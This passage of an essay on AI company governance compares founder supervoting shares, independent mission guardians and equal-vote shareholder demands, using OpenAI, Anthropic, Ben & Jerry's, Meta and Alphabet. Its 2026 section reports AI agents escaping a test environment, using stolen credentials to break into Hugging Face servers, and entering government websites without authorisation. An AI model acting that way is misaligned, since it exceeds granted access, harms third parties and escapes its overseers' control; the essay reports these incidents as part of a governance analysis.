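A second argument for founder control is that it lets founders pursue a vision in the way they think best. Goshen and Hamdani (2016) argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that founders value control for this reason, and that legal scholars are too quick to treat controlling shareholders as seeking private benefits at other investors' expense. They define a vision as any business strategy that the founder genuinely believes will earn above-market returns. This argument does not depend on shareholders being selfish or a buyer being reckless.

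Suppose a founder delays a model for six months because of worrying results in an internal test. Investors see the delay and a rival's launch. They may not have the test results, and probably could not interpret them if they did, so they have trouble telling a careful founder from a slow one. If they can remove the founder, they may do so mistakenly but in good faith. A founder who expects this may release the model on time, even if everyone involved would have wanted the delay had they understood the reason.

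This argument covers only safety commitments that the founder expects to benefit the company financially. For example, the founder might think that customers will pay more for a model they can trust, or that an accident would ruin the company. A promise to withhold a model at a permanent loss, simply because releasing it would be wrong, is not a vision in Goshen and Hamdani's sense, because the founder does not expect to make money from it.

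Founder control also protects reckless visions. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may pursue a fanciful vision because it increases his personal impact. If investors cannot distinguish a careful founder from a slow one, they probably cannot tell whether he is keeping his safety commitments either. The argument for leaving the founder alone therefore also rules out investor scrutiny, one of the few ways to check whether he deserves that freedom.

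### What founders have said

Founders had been making a less formal version of this case for years. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) credits Google's successful 2004 stock-market listing with showing founders that investors would accept dual-class shares. In their letter to prospective shareholders that year, Page and Brin wrote that the structure would make it "harder for outside parties to take over or influence Google". They wanted to pursue long-term projects without worrying about quarterly results. They also promised that the company would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains", which is close to the modern argument about safety.

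The letter's precedents were newspaper companies, including The New York Times, The Washington Post and Dow Jones, where families had used extra votes to protect serious journalism. The analogy to a safety commitment is good, because careful reporting is expensive and mostly benefits people who own no stock. But Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones in 2007, after enough of its controlling family agreed to sell, and the company controlled by the Graham family sold the Washington Post newspaper to Jeff Bezos in 2013. Extra votes let these families refuse offers for decades but did not stop them from eventually choosing to sell.

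Anthropic first responded to investor pressure by giving power to outsiders through a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to align the company's governance with its mission. In 2026, Weinberg and Pau reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes for the first time to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Anthropic has long argued that its safety mission requires this kind of control.

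These statements are weak evidence about what any particular founder will do, because a founder who wanted power for its own sake would write much the same letter. They do give outsiders a standard to hold founders to. If a company justified its voting structure by its safety mission, outsiders can more easily notice when it keeps the structure after abandoning the mission.

### Staff and suppliers who want the company to grow

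Supervoting shares protect a founder from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the group to worry about may instead be "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also own large stakes in a company's future profits. Like other investors, they want the share price to rise, but they can also damage the company by leaving, because it cannot easily replace their skills or computers.

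AI companies gave their staff a reason to favor risk by paying them in shares. A young company cannot pay the going rate for top researchers in cash, and banks rarely lend to it, so it offers shares instead. An employee on a fixed salary has reason to prefer a stable company, since a successful gamble does not raise her pay and a failed one may leave her without a job. If she holds shares worth millions, the gamble becomes attractive. Fear of losing their jobs would hold most people back, but a skilled AI developer can expect to find another job quickly.

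OpenAI is the chapter's main case. In November 2023 its board answered to a nonprofit mission, not to shareholders, so it was formally better protected from the profit motive than almost any other board in the industry. Yet after dismissing Altman, the board had to reinstate him, because most of the staff threatened to resign and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, promised them all jobs. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

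The staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares, and after the dismissal some began pulling out or considering valuing the company's equity at nothing. A sale eventually closed in February 2024, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its value a year earlier. Microsoft had even more power over the company than the staff did. Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

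*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* admits that this explanation is partly speculation. Employees may have supported Altman because they liked working for him or because the board explained itself badly. The directors also complained about his honesty rather than the release of a dangerous model. The episode shows that staff and a supplier could together defeat a board with full legal authority, but it is less clear that money was the reason.

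A controlling founder is probably harder for staff to defeat than OpenAI's board was. OpenAI's staff rallied behind a chief executive whom the directors had removed. If the founder is the chief executive, staff may have no rival inside the company to support and no vote they could win. They can still resign and join a competitor, however, and a founder who expects this may give way before anyone threatens it.

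Staff can also push a founder to keep safety commitments. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tensions at Anthropic between people hoping to gain from its stock-market listing and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. A founder with safety-minded staff might find it easier to keep a safety promise than to break it.

The chapter's proposed remedies mostly change how companies pay people. A developer could give employees more shares if it met safety targets and fewer if it had accidents. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some harms might take much longer to appear. Whoever measured safety would also control everyone's pay. Alternatively, the company could borrow from investors who accept a low return, on terms that convert the loan into shares if it abandons its mission. It could then pay staff and suppliers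 in cash, but finding enough such lenders to fund a frontier developer would be difficult.

### Four conditions

A founder's voting control protects a safety commitment only if four conditions hold. Investors must want less safety than the founder does. The founder must believe in the commitment, keep believing in it as it becomes more expensive, and be able to act on it despite pressure from rivals, staff and funders.

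Of the conditions this case depends on, the one people most often take for granted is that investors will push against safety commitments. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, describes the common worry that this pressure will grow once a developer is listed. But Hart and Zingales, in *The New Corporate Governance*, report a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may reduce a company's market value. If a developer's investors want more testing than its founder does, the founder's extra votes let him resist them, which weakens the commitment.

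Founders get supervoting shares when their business looks promising enough that investors will buy on almost any terms, whether or not the founders care about safety. Even a founder who cares about harm may accept a reckless plan if they underestimate the harm it would do. In the takeover example, a founder who expected the reckless plan to do only 5 of harm would need to give harm a weight of 0.12 to refuse, ten times the weight needed by one who correctly expected 50.

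A founder can also break a promise without becoming less ethical, because the gain from breaking it can grow. Suppose he gives harm to others a weight of 0.05 and owns 12% of the company. Dropping the safety tests would do 50 of harm, which he counts as a loss of 2.5. If dropping them would raise the company's value by 10, his share of the gain is 1.2 and he keeps the tests. If a few years later it would raise the value by 50, his share is 6 and he drops them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, sensibly suggests testing the authority to pause a release by seeing whether it survives a missed revenue target.

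Giving away shares lowers a founder's personal gain, but perhaps by less than it seems. A founder who cares about the causes that will get the money, as Anthropic's founders presumably do, still has a reason to want the shares to be worth more.

Even a founder who passes all these tests may do no good by holding back a model. Hart and Zingales consider a careful company whose rival can make the same product more cheaply by being reckless. If the careful company keeps its standards, it may lose the whole market to the rival, which then does more damage than the careful company would have done by lowering its standards a little. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm because others would do it anyway. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic takes a similar view of slowing down AI development, which it would do only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thinks Anthropic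 understates in the filing its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Funding may be the tightest constraint. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and has $131 billion on hand. It reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue. The company can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly, which probably means releasing stronger models on schedule. The founders' votes would let them order a long pause over investors' objections, but the company would still owe its suppliers unless they agreed to new terms.

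## The case for guardians who are neither founders nor investors

If founders may be reckless and investors may put money first, one answer is to give the final say to guardians of the company's mission who have no financial stake in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried versions of this, and the closest precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### Three premises

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, identify three beliefs behind the idea of appointing guardians who are neither founders nor investors. The first is that a company should serve society, and not only its investors, staff and suppliers. The second is that directors appointed by investors cannot be trusted to make the company serve society. The third is that guardians with the power to override investors can represent society effectively.

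Most people who worry about AI safety would accept that a developer should consider the interests of outsiders. Amoral drift gives them a reason to distrust directors chosen by investors, though some investors do ask for more caution. The belief in guardians is the hardest to defend. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Guardians usually choose their own successors, so neither investors nor the public can vote them out. Nobody can tie their pay to results either, because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity.

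A guardian with no financial stake makes no money from a reckless plan, so even slight concern for other people is reason enough to refuse it. But the guardian also loses no money from a decision that destroys billions of dollars of value, whereas even a founder with a small stake loses some. A guardian who wants to make a political point, or to be remembered for stopping a dangerous machine, can do so entirely at other people's expense.

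Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little, because they need investors' money and the staff's cooperation and so give way over time. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that guardians may also cause "double trouble" by doing too much, harming investors and setting back their own mission at the same time.

The paper identifies only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mission-driven bodies also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but those companies have no such outside investors. A charitable trust controls Hershey, but it needs Hershey's profits to run a school, so its interests mostly match those of other shareholders. Fried, a co-author, discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes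 the paper covers.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and kept control through dual-class shares after selling stock to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the business. To secure the deal, Unilever accepted a board it could not control. Nine of the 11 seats went to independent directors, who elected one another, and only they could remove a fellow independent director. They had authority over the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive.

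This worked for about two decades, at least in public. The directors say that when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, they objected that it would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept it open. If that is accurate, the guardians did their job, at some cost to the owner and without a public fight.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, moved to end sales in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, against Unilever's wishes. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Under Israeli law, Zinger could not refuse to sell in the territories while selling in Israel, so ending sales in the territories meant, in practice, leaving Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added to the announcement a promise that the brand would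 stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors told NBC that this was not their position.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the company lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to expire, ownership of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had set out to end those sales, but the settlement let Zinger continue them indefinitely.

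Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left only the owner's two appointees on the board. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter call this a spectacular failure. They are right on the main point, but some of the damage they list had other causes. Unilever also published disappointing results around the time of the announcement, and the Reuters headline they cite for its chief executive's later departure mentions a "GSK debacle" and an activist investor, but not Ben & Jerry's. The directors also won concessions in a settlement of their own lawsuit. Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and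 regular purchases from Palestinian almond farmers, although the directors later sued again, claiming that it had not kept its word.

The boycott may also have exceeded the directors' authority. The company's founding documents list priorities such as sustainable farming, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and describe the mission as "nonpartisan". If Fried and Reiter are right that the boycott did not fit this description, the directors were pursuing a mission of their own rather than pursuing the assigned one too hard.

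The directors could decide what the brand stood for, but the people who ran the website and signed the contracts worked for someone else. This limit on the directors' power is a more practical lesson, and the one that applies best to AI companies.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's guardians had much wider powers. From 2019, a nonprofit's directors had full control of the for-profit company that ran OpenAI's business, and they chose their own successors. Investors received a notice suggesting that they view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

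On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman. The other two board members were Altman and Brockman. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's mission, which called for safe AGI that benefits everyone and did not mention OpenAI's survival.

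On 19 November the directors appointed a new interim chief executive and told staff that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Sutskever and Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier. On 22 November the board agreed to Altman's return. Only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

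The directors' reasons for acting are still disputed. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made their job harder. Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently at least part of the reason. They rely on press reports that directors thought Altman was commercialising products too quickly, and that he had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. They concede that the directors might simply have disliked him. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had prompted the decision.

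Trust and safety are harder to separate than the review's conclusion suggests. OpenAI's board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information cannot supervise safety if they do not believe him, even if they have no complaint about any particular model. Still, if the board dismissed its chief executive mainly out of distrust, the episode is weaker evidence about guardians who go too far for the sake of safety, because ordinary directors also dismiss chief executives they distrust.

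The attempt clearly did not achieve its aim. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing companies. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that safety seemed to have suffered overall, though he did not claim that the directors had done the wrong thing. An overall loss of safety is plausible but hard to prove, because some of the researchers who left might have gone anyway. The departures also added to the number of frontier developers, which worsens the unilateralist's curse.

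### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, partly to satisfy a new investor. It dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve it. In October 2025 they accepted a structure in which the business is a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

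OpenAI's foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation can also remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the foundation chooses the replacements. On safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must normally also weigh shareholders' financial interests.

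The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. If the committee neglects its job, the attorneys general can in principle step in, though Fried and Reiter doubt they have the will or the means to do so effectively.

This is formally a stronger safety veto than any shareholder vote could provide. In practice, an internal advisory group assesses the model's risks, and Altman or his stand-in decides whether to release it. The committee then has to find a problem that management missed or accepted, and stop a launch that management wants.

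Most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said that outsiders cannot easily tell how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to publish so little.

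It is unclear how independent these directors are of Altman. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board, but this cannot be entirely right, because D'Angelo, who sits on it, was among the directors who dismissed him. Fried and Reiter say only that the new members presumably got their seats partly because people expected them to act differently from their predecessors.

The foundation's 26% stake gives it a financial interest too. Its directors could not keep the gains from a profitable release, but they could spend them on causes they favour. The charter requires the company's directors to ignore such gains when safety is at issue, but nobody can check whether they do.

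### What happened in 2026

OpenAI has investors and a powerful chief executive, but no founder holds a majority of its votes. Its recent conduct is therefore some evidence of how a developer behaves when no founder has voting control.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Financial Times reported that in the same month OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*.

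On 18 August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it again paused training of its most advanced models, until 1 October, after finding that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. On 28 September the company delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried about what it might do without permission.

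In about six weeks, OpenAI, which has no controlling founder, stopped training twice and held back a model. This is evidence against the view that only a founder with a majority can make such a sacrifice. The sacrifice may have been modest, however. The September pause lasted less than two weeks, and both pauses followed embarrassing incidents at a time of growing public pressure. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. It had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, so a break in training may have cost it less than usual.

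It is also unclear whether the guardians had much to do with these decisions. Managers announced them, and Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals, at a staff meeting. The committee may have pressed for the decisions in private, but Altman seems to have supported slowing down. The committee will face a harder test if it wants to stop a release and he does not.

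In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices, and thought the company could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. A guardian who writes this on joining shows no obvious sign of capture by management. His statement also suggests that the industry's safety oversight, including OpenAI's, had so far done too little.

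On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job.

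The three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Balesni says he was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and had discussed this work with board members and senior executives. Wang says she still had access to an executive's account after asking the company to revoke it, opened a sensitive email there by accident, and reported it within minutes. They also warn that former colleagues are afraid to speak up because conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get them fired.

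OpenAI has not explained the dismissals in enough detail for outsiders to judge who is right. Companies have to enforce confidentiality, and a controlling founder could have dismissed the same people. But the committee depends on staff to tell it when a model is dangerous. If they stop, its veto loses much of its value even though the charter hasn't changed. The attorneys general gave the committee a veto over company actions "relating to safety and security", but it is not clear whether firing a safety researcher is such an action.

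### Do guardians do too much?

For someone concerned with safety, the losses at Unilever and OpenAI are not in themselves a failure. Guardians exist to make decisions that investors would not make, and some of those decisions will be expensive. Fried and Reiter accept this, and say an arrangement has clearly failed only when the guardians also undermine the mission as they themselves understand it.

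A guardian who cares only about the mission still has to consider whether an intervention will hold. Suppose it succeeds with probability *s* and advances the mission by *M*, and otherwise it collapses and sets the mission back by *L*. It is worth attempting when

**s > L / (M + L)**

If failure would do half as much damage as success would do good, the guardian should act when the chance of success, *s*, is better than one in three. Investors' losses are not in the formula, but larger losses lower *s* because people with more to lose will fight harder.

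On this view, both boards may have overestimated *s*. Ben & Jerry's directors did not control the staff or contracts they needed, and OpenAI's directors had the legal authority but lost the employees' support. These were failures of practical judgment more than of excessive concern for the mission, which suggests smaller interventions. Halting one model threatens far fewer people's money and loyalties than removing the chief executive, so OpenAI's present committee should find its veto easier to enforce than the old board found Altman's dismissal.

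The record is too short to support a strong conclusion either way. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both arrangements broke down. If the chance of a breakdown were 50%, both would still break down a quarter of the time. Together, the two companies have also spent more than 30 years under such guardians, with one public breakdown each. Nobody has compared that rate with how often controlling founders or ordinary boards make mistakes as serious.

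Fried and Reiter prefer guardians whom a large majority of investors can dismiss, as Anthropic's investors could when the paper was written, but they admit that such guardians are more likely to do too little. They say they do not know whether OpenAI's better-protected guardians are good for society. In the short run they expect little drama, because OpenAI's rivals have caught up and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They worry about the guardians' successors, whom nobody can predict. When Unilever accepted Ben & Jerry's independent board in 2000, nobody expected the board to start a fight over Israel 21 years later.

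Guardians, like cautious founders, cannot stop a competitor from building what they block. Fried and Reiter also doubt that many companies will choose guardians voluntarily. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted a guardian structure when they left OpenAI and started their own AI companies, which supports that prediction.

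## The case for equal votes, and what investors have asked for

Most large investors who object to founder control ask for one vote per share rather than for guardians. They want shareholders to be able to replace a founder who takes reckless risks with their money.

The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds, endowments and other large investors, made equal votes for each share its first policy in 1985. In a letter of 9 June 2026, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, it asked Musk and SpaceX's board to list the company with a single class of voting stock. If SpaceX insisted on two classes, the council wanted a sunset clause, a charter term that would end the extra votes after seven years unless each class voted to keep them. It also wanted a mostly independent board, with an independent chair or a lead director who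 had real power over the agenda.

The council also objected to a bylaw requiring shareholders to hold 3% of the voting shares to put a proposal on the ballot. At the $1.7 trillion valuation reported before the listing, that is about $51 billion of stock. Officials who oversee public pension money in New York, Maryland, Illinois and several other states signed the letter. In a letter listed in Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control*, the comptrollers of New York City and New York State and the California pension fund CalPERS made similar demands, but SpaceX kept its ten-vote shares.

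The council described its concern as "accountability to shareholders who provide the company capital" and did not mention harm from AI models. Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with shareholders of technology companies, does connect shareholder accountability to such harm. Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) argues that AI is too important to leave to a few "founder kings" who answer to neither investors nor the public. It cites social media companies, where it says founders shielded from investors made decisions that hurt users and returns. Open MIC wants investors to act before AI developers go public, while investors can still refuse to buy.

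Equal votes would help most when a reckless decision endangers the company itself. If a founder with 13% of the equity plans a release that could bring ruinous lawsuits, the owners of the other 87% have good reason to stop it, and with equal votes they could replace the directors. The interests of investors and the public conflict when a release is profitable for the company but harmful to everyone else, although Open MIC treats accountability to the two groups as closely related.

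Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, reply that scattered shareholders supervise managers poorly. They describe this as the classic worry about modern companies, and argue that a controlling shareholder solves it. They add that Enron and Lehman Brothers had no supervoting shares when they collapsed. Their AI example is Alphabet, whose founders ignored years of pressure from Wall Street analysts to cut spending on long-term projects, including DeepMind. This is decent evidence that founder control protects long-term research, but poor evidence that it protects safety, since Sonnenfeld and Tian count the result as a lead in the "AI arms race".

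### Investors who own the whole market

A stronger case for equal votes rests on shareholders' other investments. An index fund owns a small part of every large listed company, so when one company profits by harming others, the fund bears some of the losses.

Suppose an investor owns a fraction *a* of an AI developer and a fraction *m* of every other listed company. A release would add *g* to the developer's value and take *h* from the value of the others. The investor loses overall when

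**mh > ag**

For an index fund, the two fractions are about equal, so it loses whenever *h* is greater than *g*. The release discussed earlier would earn the developer $2 billion and do $20 billion of harm to everyone else. Suppose a quarter of that harm, $5 billion, falls on other listed companies, perhaps through cyberattacks. A fund that owns 5% of every company would gain $100 million from the developer and lose $250 million on the rest, so it should oppose the release. A founder who owns 13% of the developer and nothing else would still want it.

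An investor who owns shares across the whole market also has less reason to want developers to race. If one developer delays a model and its customers switch to a rival, the investor loses little because it owns part of the rival too.

But the argument has large gaps. The fund does not bear the other $15 billion of harm, because it falls on people and not on companies. A chatbot that made teenagers miserable without lowering any company's profits would cost the fund nothing. If AI cuts costs across the economy, the fund may want models released faster, whatever the risk to the public. An investor who does not care which rival wins would also be happy for the rivals to stop competing on price.

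### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a veteran filer of shareholder proposals, tried to turn this reasoning into a legal duty by suing Meta's directors, and Zuckerberg as controlling shareholder, in Delaware. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that promotes the whole-market view, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) rejected McRitchie's argument that directors must manage Meta for the good of the whole economy. McRitchie reasoned that directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, that prudent stockholders diversify, and that the return on a diversified portfolio roughly follows the whole economy. Meta's ownership suited the theory well, since institutions held 75% of its publicly traded shares. McRitchie alleged that Meta had put engagement ahead of users' safety,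 and he contrasted the $5 billion that its board cited as safety spending with the $44 billion that Meta spent on share buybacks in 2021.

The court dismissed the case on 30 April 2024. Laster held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, and that nearly two centuries of American law rest on this assumption. He wrote that McRitchie had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", the economists' term for costs that a business imposes on others. Laster was not persuaded that a duty to diversified investors would work better, but he noted that a company could adopt one by writing it into its charter.

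The ruling would limit the whole-market argument even if Meta had equal votes. Shareholders may vote for any reason, so index funds could elect cautious directors, but those directors would still owe their duty to investors in Meta. They could hold back a model because an accident would damage Meta in the long run, and courts would rarely second-guess that judgment, but they could not openly give up Meta's profits to protect the other companies in a fund's portfolio. A new charter could free them to do so, but adopting one at Meta today would require Zuckerberg's votes.

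The decision matters less at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose directors have wider duties because both are public benefit corporations. It does not bind courts in Texas, where SpaceX moved its legal home in 2024.

McRitchie's theory also conflicts with the incentive argument against founders with small stakes. On Bebchuk and Kastiel's account, Zuckerberg would make better decisions if he owned more of Meta, because he would bear more of the losses. McRitchie complained that Zuckerberg and the other directors had too much of their wealth in Meta and too little elsewhere. Meta requires its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock. That rule should make them more careful with Meta's money, but if McRitchie is right, it should also make them less careful about losses outside the company.

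### How shareholders voted on AI

Votes at Meta and Alphabet give some evidence of what ordinary shareholders want. Neither company publishes results by class of share, but anyone can estimate how outside investors voted by subtracting the founders' votes. If *F* is the number of votes for a proposal, *A* the number against, and *Z* the number held by founders who voted against, support among everyone else is

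**F / (F + A − Z)**

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1,313 million votes for equal voting and 3,648 million against. Zuckerberg holds 3,419 million votes, which leaves 229 million against from everyone else:

**1,313 / (1,313 + 229) = 85%**

The assumption that he voted against the proposal is safe, because all the other shareholders together cast only about 1,550 million votes on it, fewer than the 3,648 million votes against.

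At Alphabet, Page and Brin held 7,474 million of the 14,181 million votes, or 52.7%. The equal-vote proposal there received 3,847 million votes for and 8,503 million against. Subtracting the founders' votes leaves 1,029 million against, so support without them was 79%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) puts it at 96%, but that calculation removes every ten-vote share, including about 884 million votes that belong to other holders. The 96% figure is right only if those holders all voted with the board.

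| What shareholders asked for | Company and year | All votes | Without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | Meta, 2026 | 26.5% | 85% |
| One vote per share | Alphabet, 2026 | 31.2% | 79% |
| One vote per share | Alphabet, 2025 | 30.7% | about 76% |
| Report on risks from the data used in AI | Meta, 2026 | 10.2% | 33% |
| Report on risks from the data used in AI | Meta, 2025 | 9.9% | about 32% |
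| Report on risks from the data used in AI | Alphabet, 2026 | 12.3% | 31% |
| Report on risks from the data used in AI | Alphabet, 2025 | 12.4% | about 31% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet, 2026 | 9.3% | 24% |
| Assessment of how AI chatbots affect data protection | Meta, 2026 | 6.6% | 21% |
| Report on meeting climate goals as AI uses more energy | Meta, 2026 | 6.9% | 22% |
| Report on meeting climate goals as AI uses more energy | Alphabet, 2026 | 7.4% | 19% |
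| Formal AI oversight by the board's audit committee | Alphabet, 2026 | 3.7% | 10% |
| Report on water use and AI | Alphabet, 2026 | 1.5% | 4% |

The Meta figures without Zuckerberg's votes match those in *Meta AGM Results*. The 2025 totals come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) and, for equal voting at Alphabet, from Equibles. The 2025 estimates in the last column assume that the founders' voting power was the same as in 2026.

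Outside investors clearly want equal votes, but they would still have defeated every AI proposal in the table if votes had been equal. The proposals were also modest. Most asked for a report, and none asked either company to delay a model, test it longer or withhold it. The best-supported AI proposal came from the conservative National Legal and Policy Center and concerned improper use of data.

Support is falling too. Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote, found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The mix of proposals changed, so the decline doesn't prove that investors care less. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless they see a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Alphabet, for instance, could answer the request for audit committee oversight by pointing to a risk committee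 it had created in October 2025, although that committee met only once that year.

Two of the results bear more directly on harm to outsiders. A proposal that Meta report on tying executives' pay to child safety won only 11% without Zuckerberg's votes. The climate proposal in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) explicitly made the whole-market argument that climate change could reduce returns for "long-term diversified investors", and it won 19% without the founders' votes. Many of Alphabet's shareholders are investors of this kind, and most of them either rejected the argument or thought the proposed report would not help.

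Outside investors were more favourable than the founders to every proposal in the table, assuming the founders followed their boards' advice, so these votes don't show that shareholders want less safety. But investors who wanted faster releases would have had no reason to file a proposal, because both companies were already moving quickly. The votes therefore don't show what those investors would do if Meta or Alphabet gave up billions of dollars to keep a safety commitment.

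### What OpenAI's funders asked for

Investors in private companies rarely need to win a shareholder vote because they can set conditions before they invest. At OpenAI, investors used this power to change the company's structure.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank took part. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to for-profit status within two years.

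SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, attached a stricter condition to a larger sum in March 2025. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an investment of up to $40 billion, including $10 billion that it planned to pass on to other investors. SoftBank would provide the first $10 billion in April. It would provide another $30 billion in December if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, with a little extra time in some circumstances. If OpenAI did not, the second payment would fall to $10 billion, so half of the promised money depended on the restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could look for other investors to fill the gap.

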